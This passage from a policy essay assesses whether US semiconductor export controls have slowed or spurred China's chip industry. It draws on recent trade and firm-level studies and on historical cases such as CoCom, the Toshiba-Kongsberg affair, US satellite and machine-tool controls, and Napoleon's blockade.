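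However, Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign equipment after the broader controls of October 2022. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares exports of controlled goods to China with exports of the same goods to other countries and exports of uncontrolled chip-related goods to China.

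American chip exports to China fell by about 22%, though this estimate is only weakly significant. American equipment exports to China did not fall measurably, while other countries' rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%, but Taiwan's fell by 38%.

American equipment sales held up, so the extra machines mostly added to purchases of American equipment rather than replacing them. The most likely explanation is stockpiling, since Chinese firms had a strong incentive to buy before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. Bonnet and colleagues could not tell advanced machines from older ones in the customs data, so many of the extra machines may have been for making ordinary chips.

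The rush helped Chinese chipmakers expand, but it probably hurt Chinese toolmakers at first, because the chipmakers bought foreign machines when they might otherwise have bought local ones. A control can therefore speed up substitution at one stage of the supply chain and delay it at another.

### What American suppliers lost

China could also catch up because American companies slow down, if lost sales lead them to do less research, as Bown described. Crosignani and colleagues found that when BIS listed a Chinese customer, its American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and they did not find new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the lost sales.

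The $130 billion covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings across all industries from 2010 to 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* mistakenly ties the whole sum to the October 2022 chip rule.

Companies don't necessarily cut research when their share prices fall. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared research spending at thirty leading chip companies in the two years before each control with spending in the two years after. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. After the 2022 controls, it rose by 68% at affected companies and by 27% at the others. Schumacher found no company whose managers told investors that the controls had reduced its innovation.

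The controls did not necessarily cause the larger increase because, as Schumacher points out, the companies hit in 2022 were the ones selling into the AI boom. He has shown that research can grow quickly despite the controls, but it might have grown by more than 68% without them. Consistent with this, the New York Fed study found no significant fall in capital spending. So far there is little sign of the downward spiral that the industry feared, though the boom could make one hard to detect.

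### China's share of its own market

Estimates of the share of chipmaking equipment that China buys from domestic suppliers differ considerably. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a domestic share of 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and forecasts 39% by 2030. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure for 2025 is 35%, up from 25% in 2024 and above a target of 30%, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

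SEMI, the equipment makers' association, puts China's total equipment spending in 2025 at $49.3 billion. The two estimates therefore differ by almost $6 billion, and even by the higher one, foreign suppliers received about $32 billion.

China's progress in sourcing chipmaking equipment domestically varies by type of machine. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* that the domestic share of equipment has passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, but Yole Group still calls lithography a long-term challenge.

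Beijing mandates some of this demand. Chinese chipmakers that add capacity reportedly have to buy at least half of the new equipment from domestic suppliers, and the government wants the domestic share to reach 70% in mature processes by 2027, TrendForce (2026) reported in February. American controls make this requirement easier to justify to chipmakers that would rather import, but they are not the only reason local toolmakers have guaranteed customers.

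Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from somewhat over 300,000 to 572,000, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix's (凤凰网) *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's gain therefore made up for at most about half of the fall in Nvidia's shipments.

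The five largest Chinese suppliers that IDC names together have 47% of the market. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts the share of all domestic makers above half but reports that Nvidia is still ahead in training the most advanced models. IDC's shares appear to be based on the number of chips, regardless of speed, so they overstate China's share of the computing power. Nvidia would probably have lost some of these sales even without export controls, since Chinese regulators had been discouraging purchases of its chips.

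### What would have happened without the controls?

Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, argues in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS, that controls are "a self-inflicted wound" because they push China towards independence. He concedes, though, that there is little or no evidence on how large this effect is. Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman of CSIS reply that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls, as FDD also argues. They add that the important question is whether China would have advanced faster or slower without the controls.

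That is the right question, but supporters of the controls don't have the evidence to answer it either. They argue that the controls have delayed China, and note that Chinese chips and machines are still behind and that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips. The smuggling premium shows that the controls raise costs for Chinese developers. China's lag is much weaker evidence of the controls' effect, since China was behind before them and would probably still be behind without them.

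China's subsidies make it hard to know how fast its chip industry would have grown without the controls. Beijing had already set a target, under "Made in China 2025", for domestic chips to supply 70% of the Chinese market by 2025. Bonnet and colleagues put the national chip fund's first phase at about $20 billion and its second, which began in 2019, at $28 billion. They think the sharp rise in Chinese chip production during 2023 came from new factories built with years of subsidies. In May 2024 Beijing announced another $47.5 billion, about as much as the first two phases together.

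The extra money in the fund is an effect of the controls only if Beijing wouldn't have spent it without them. National totals and market shares can't show whether Beijing would have, because China has had both the subsidies and the controls since 2019.

Comparisons between firms or products are better at separating the effects of controls from those of subsidies. Liu and colleagues come closest to doing so, though their method would fail if Beijing was already favouring the goods that BIS kept on its list. That is possible, since BIS chose those goods mainly for their military value, and the Chinese military presumably valued them too.

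Albertson and colleagues can remove the effect of subsidies that listed and unlisted firms both receive, but not the effect of special help for listed firms, so their estimates measure the damage that remains after any such help. Bonnet and colleagues face a similar difficulty if industrial policy raised China's demand for the specific machines that Washington restricted. When they allowed for changes in demand for broader groups of products, the estimated rise in third-country equipment exports fell from 66% to about 37%. Schumacher's comparison of chip companies does not correct for the AI boom.

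Even a perfect comparison between firms would not measure the controls' effect on China's total research. If affected firms hired engineers away from comparison firms, the gap in patents would widen without China doing any more research.

Commentators often skip these steps. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis*, for example, combines the New York Fed's findings with a study of controls on dual-use technology and infers that American pressure "appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation". The evidence supports this well if innovation means patents and research effort, but it doesn't show that China will make the most advanced chips any sooner.

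The goods that BIS controlled in 2007 were also easier to do without than an EUV machine. Chinese firms were already buying many of them from other countries, and they could often redesign a product around whatever was missing. A chipmaker can't use redesign to get the same result as an EUV machine at the same cost. A Chinese company that built one would have an enormous captive market, so the payoff would be very high, but the chance of success is low and the development cost is huge. The 2007 results are little help in judging whether the larger payoff outweighs the lower odds and higher cost.

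The strong form is more plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers were closer to their foreign rivals and may have needed little more than customers willing to put up with early models. Better etching and deposition machines help even with advanced chips, because printing a layer in several passes requires more of both steps. But China can't match the best foreign factories until someone in China can build advanced lithography machines.

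## What do earlier attempts to deny technology show?

The studies of Chinese firms cover only a few years, which is too short to show whether China can build its own advanced lithography machines over decades. The Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc lasted more than forty years, so they offer evidence over a longer period.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the committee as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty behind it. Its members kept their procedures secret, partly to hide them from Moscow and partly to avoid political disputes at home. They maintained separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. A dual-use item could be listed if it was used mainly to make weapons, if it contained know-how that would help to make them, or if the Soviet bloc lacked it and was unlikely to catch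 up soon.

CoCom's members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict and on any exceptions for particular sales. But CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government decided whether to bring a sale to the committee. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American company, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then agreed because France was already selling similar ones. CoCom rejected the sale because France had never admitted to its own sales, so Cyril Bath lost the order and the Soviet Union got its presses anyway.

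At first, American aid helped hold the arrangement together. A 1951 law cut off US aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc, a serious threat to governments still rebuilding after the war. By the 1980s that threat had lost its force. Foreign companies were also making leading products outside the United States, and Bown notes in his account of the Toshiba affair that US export law did not reach them there.

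### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A spy ring inside the US Navy had told Moscow that the Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers need more precisely shaped blades, so the Soviet Union looked in the West for a machine that could cut them. In 1980 its trade agency approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

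In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for about $17 million. Each could move along nine axes at once to shape a propeller nine metres across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that CoCom barred the export of machines with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that its machines had two and would go to an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg made matching claims to officials in Oslo, and both companies got their export licences. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, and Toshiba Machine sold four more, with five axes each, in 1983.

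An employee of the trading company may have exposed the sale by writing to CoCom after a failed attempt at blackmail, although Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from other clues. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), one officer's personal account, reports that Washington raised the matter with Tokyo in 1986 and that Tokyo denied the sale until the following spring.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, lengthened prison terms for violators and promised to double its staff of about 40 export inspectors. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In August 1988, Congress passed a trade bill with sanctions against both firms.

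The Reagan administration had opposed the sanctions because it feared that allies would be less willing to take part in CoCom if the United States alone punished them. CoCom relied on governments to investigate their own companies, and a government has less reason to investigate thoroughly if a major employer will lose its American sales as a result. Wrubel adds that Washington could do little to a violator that did little business in the United States, and Kongsberg sold almost nothing there. But Tokyo opened its investigation only once the press had the story and Congress was taking an interest, so the threat of sanctions may have been useful even if imposing them was not.

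Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and one Pentagon official thought the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. These figures deserve caution because the CIA officer recalls that people in the Defense Department used the case to argue for more submarine funding, and the company claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the Soviets already had French equipment for the job.

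### Three lessons, and the argument from lead time

In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, September 2025), political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom.

Control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement. American officials meant to restrict a few military technologies, but the Soviet army also used ordinary industrial goods, and every crisis brought demands for more controls. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, politicians who had ignored such equipment began to treat it as strategic. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists give officials more licences to check and more companies a reason to cheat. The chip controls have grown too, but less steadily than Lind and Mastanduno expected. Three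 months after they predicted further expansion under Trump, he opened the way for H200 sales.

The Soviet Union also obtained much of what CoCom tried to deny it. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

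The third lesson is that allies quarrelled even when conditions favoured cooperation. They had a common enemy nearby, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of their trade. Yet when the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline in the early 1980s, Margaret Thatcher said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions.

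Security analysts can reply that CoCom was only meant to buy time, as the Bucy Report saw it. A September 1987 White House statement gives CoCom's purpose as protecting the West's "qualitative technology edge" (Reagan Library 1987). By that standard, a leak matters less if the copy arrives late, as it did in computing. The Soviet RIAD mainframe copied IBM's 360 and 370 series, and by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production plant, the technology had advanced. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

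It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag came from the controls, and even the size of the lag is uncertain. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated the American lead in electronics at two to five years, less than half the lead the Pentagon later calculated for about the same period.

Industries that could buy Western equipment openly provide better evidence, because they should have caught up if denial was the main obstacle. Hanson found that the Soviet chemical industry imported Western plants and then stayed dependent on them. Its managers were so reluctant to work things out themselves that they made a British supplier specify how many times to turn a valve, and that the operator should use both hands. Soviet managers had to meet output quotas, and installing anything new put those at risk. Civilian computing would therefore probably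 have lagged even without CoCom.

The Soviet military was different because it had priority for engineers, money and equipment. Two of the Toshiba machines were in place by the end of 1983. Keeping a machine from a customer like that could make a real difference. Chinese companies are more like the Soviet military than the Soviet chemical industry, in that they can make good use of a machine that gets through. That makes enforcement more valuable, but they are also much more capable of building a substitute.

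### Did controls cost America its machine tools and satellites?

Sceptics often warn that export controls cause domestic firms to lose markets to foreign rivals. They usually cite two American industries, and in both cases the United States imposed stricter controls than its allies did. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, has 42 members and a common control list, but it names no target countries, and each government decides what to license.

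Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) studied export controls on machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, a Commerce Department study. They found that an American company waited about three and a half months for a licence to sell a five-axis machine to China, while a Swiss competitor waited two to four weeks. American producers estimated that the controls had cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, with German and French companies often taking the orders.

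The US share of world exports in the relevant trade categories fell from 7.4% in 2002 to 4.3% in 2007. But the producers' own estimate of about $24 million a year accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of that 3.1-point fall, since world exports in these categories were worth $17 billion in 2007.

The industry's worst decline came earlier. In *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry*, Finegold, Brendley and colleagues (1994) report that the United States was the world's largest producer at the start of the 1980s but made less than half as much as Japanese and German firms by the end of the decade. By then, the U.S. government had decided to protect the home market, where export controls were not holding American firms back. In a study for the Pentagon, *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008) attribute the decline to the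 industry's choice to focus on American carmakers and leave other customers to foreign firms.

A better criticism is that the controls no longer denied China much. Watts and colleagues found that China could already make five-axis milling machines with positioning accuracy comparable to that of American ones, and they recommended easing the rules. The original worry about military use was reasonable, though. The General Accounting Office (1996) reported in *Sensitive Machine Tool Exports to China* that some machine tools sold to China for making airliners had ended up at a plant that built fighters and cruise missiles.

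The satellite controls followed the failure of a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite in 1996. American companies helped investigate the failure, and Congress feared that this had also helped China's missile programme. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the State Department's stricter weapons rules, known as ITAR. European manufacturers soon began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites.

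Estimates of what happened next vary widely. An industry column in Via Satellite (2000) counted contracts. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS commentary, used manufacturing revenue. Van Atta and colleagues looked at geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The Space Review gives the highest starting figure.

| Source | American share before the change | American share after it |
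|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Van Atta and colleagues | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |
| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |

Statisticians record revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order, so Hoffner's "before" period mostly reflects orders from a time when the weapons rules also applied. Contracts respond sooner, but seven months is very short for a market with so few sales. The American share of revenue was 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006. The dot-com crash also bankrupted some American satellite operators. Van Atta and colleagues found only one major customer, Canada's Telesat, that left American manufacturers for good after the rules changed. Arabsat also blamed the rules, but it had never bought an American satellite.

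In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the trade lobbyist William Reinsch said the market share U.S. satellite makers had given up was "permanently lost". Two years later, the U.S. share was 69%, with ITAR, the U.S. arms-export rules, still in force. The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licences.

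So the claim that the controls ruined the American industry looks weak. But the controls also failed to hold China back. Chinese operators bought European and Israeli satellites while China developed its own, and Van Atta and colleagues conclude that the policy failed if its aim was to keep China behind. They also think the controls probably encouraged foreign governments to build up their own industries.

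### Napoleon's blockade

The best evidence that isolation can build a lasting industry comes from cotton spinning. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) studied the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars, when fighting and blockade disrupted imports of British yarn. Britain had mechanised its spinning and could undersell French producers. The war closed the direct routes to northern France, so British goods came in by longer routes through southern Europe. This gave the north much more protection from British competition, while protection in the south changed less.

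Juhász compared the growth of mechanised spinning in regions where the cost of trading with Britain rose a lot and those where it rose less. This was a natural experiment because the regions had not chosen how much protection they got. The better-protected regions added more spinning capacity. They still had more mechanised spinning long after peace brought British competition back, and their industrial output per person, measured as value added, stayed higher into the second half of the century, though not beyond.

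If spinners moved north, a comparison between regions could show growth where there was only relocation. Juhász (2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports evidence that makes it less likely that relocation fully explains the result. As late as 1850, France and Belgium had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries that the wars had not protected.

This supports the sceptics on finished chips. A ban on Nvidia's best products protects Huawei from competition, roughly as the blockade protected French spinners. It is much weaker evidence about chipmaking equipment. Britain had also banned exports of spinning machinery, but that ban applied to every French region, so comparing regions can't measure its effect. The French also already knew how to build spinning machines, whereas nobody in China has matched ASML's machines.

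Juhász warns against applying the result too freely. She told the American Economic Association that protecting a young industry works only for countries behind the technological frontier, as China is in lithography. She also pointed out that multinational companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily. This movement could help a follower catch up faster than France did, but export controls are meant to stop it.

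### How chips compare

The number of suppliers supports the security analysts' view. France could undo a CoCom refusal, and several countries sold five-axis machines and satellites, whereas ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines. Other chipmaking equipment has more suppliers. In Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024), the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that less restricted foreign competitors were taking market share in China from American firms. However, Bonnet and colleagues found that American sales held up.

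Fast technical change also supports the analysts' case, as long as the leaders keep advancing. It made Soviet copies of Western chips obsolete, while five-axis machines changed slowly enough for China to catch up. AI developers need more time and electricity when they use older chips. Weapons designers may not be hindered by them, since Van Atta and colleagues found in 2008 that the chips in the most advanced American military systems were mostly far behind the commercial state of the art.

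China's large market and skilled engineers support the sceptics' case. The Soviet Union had good engineers but no large consumer market to pay for better chips. China has both, and after absorbing foreign solar technology it came to supply about 80% of the world's solar cell exports. Its size also makes the controls more expensive for the countries that impose them. American satellite makers could recover without Chinese customers because China had never bought many satellites, but China is one of the biggest markets for chipmaking equipment.

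The comparison with CoCom also favours the sceptics on allied agreement. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese firms stockpile during the talks. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. Lind and Mastanduno advise against founding a new CoCom, because some countries would refuse to join if they had to choose sides openly. Washington needs cooperation from fewer governments than it did under CoCom, and the foreign direct product rule gives it leverage over foreign chipmakers that it never had over Toshiba Machine. But if it uses that leverage against unwilling allies, it risks repeating the pipeline dispute.
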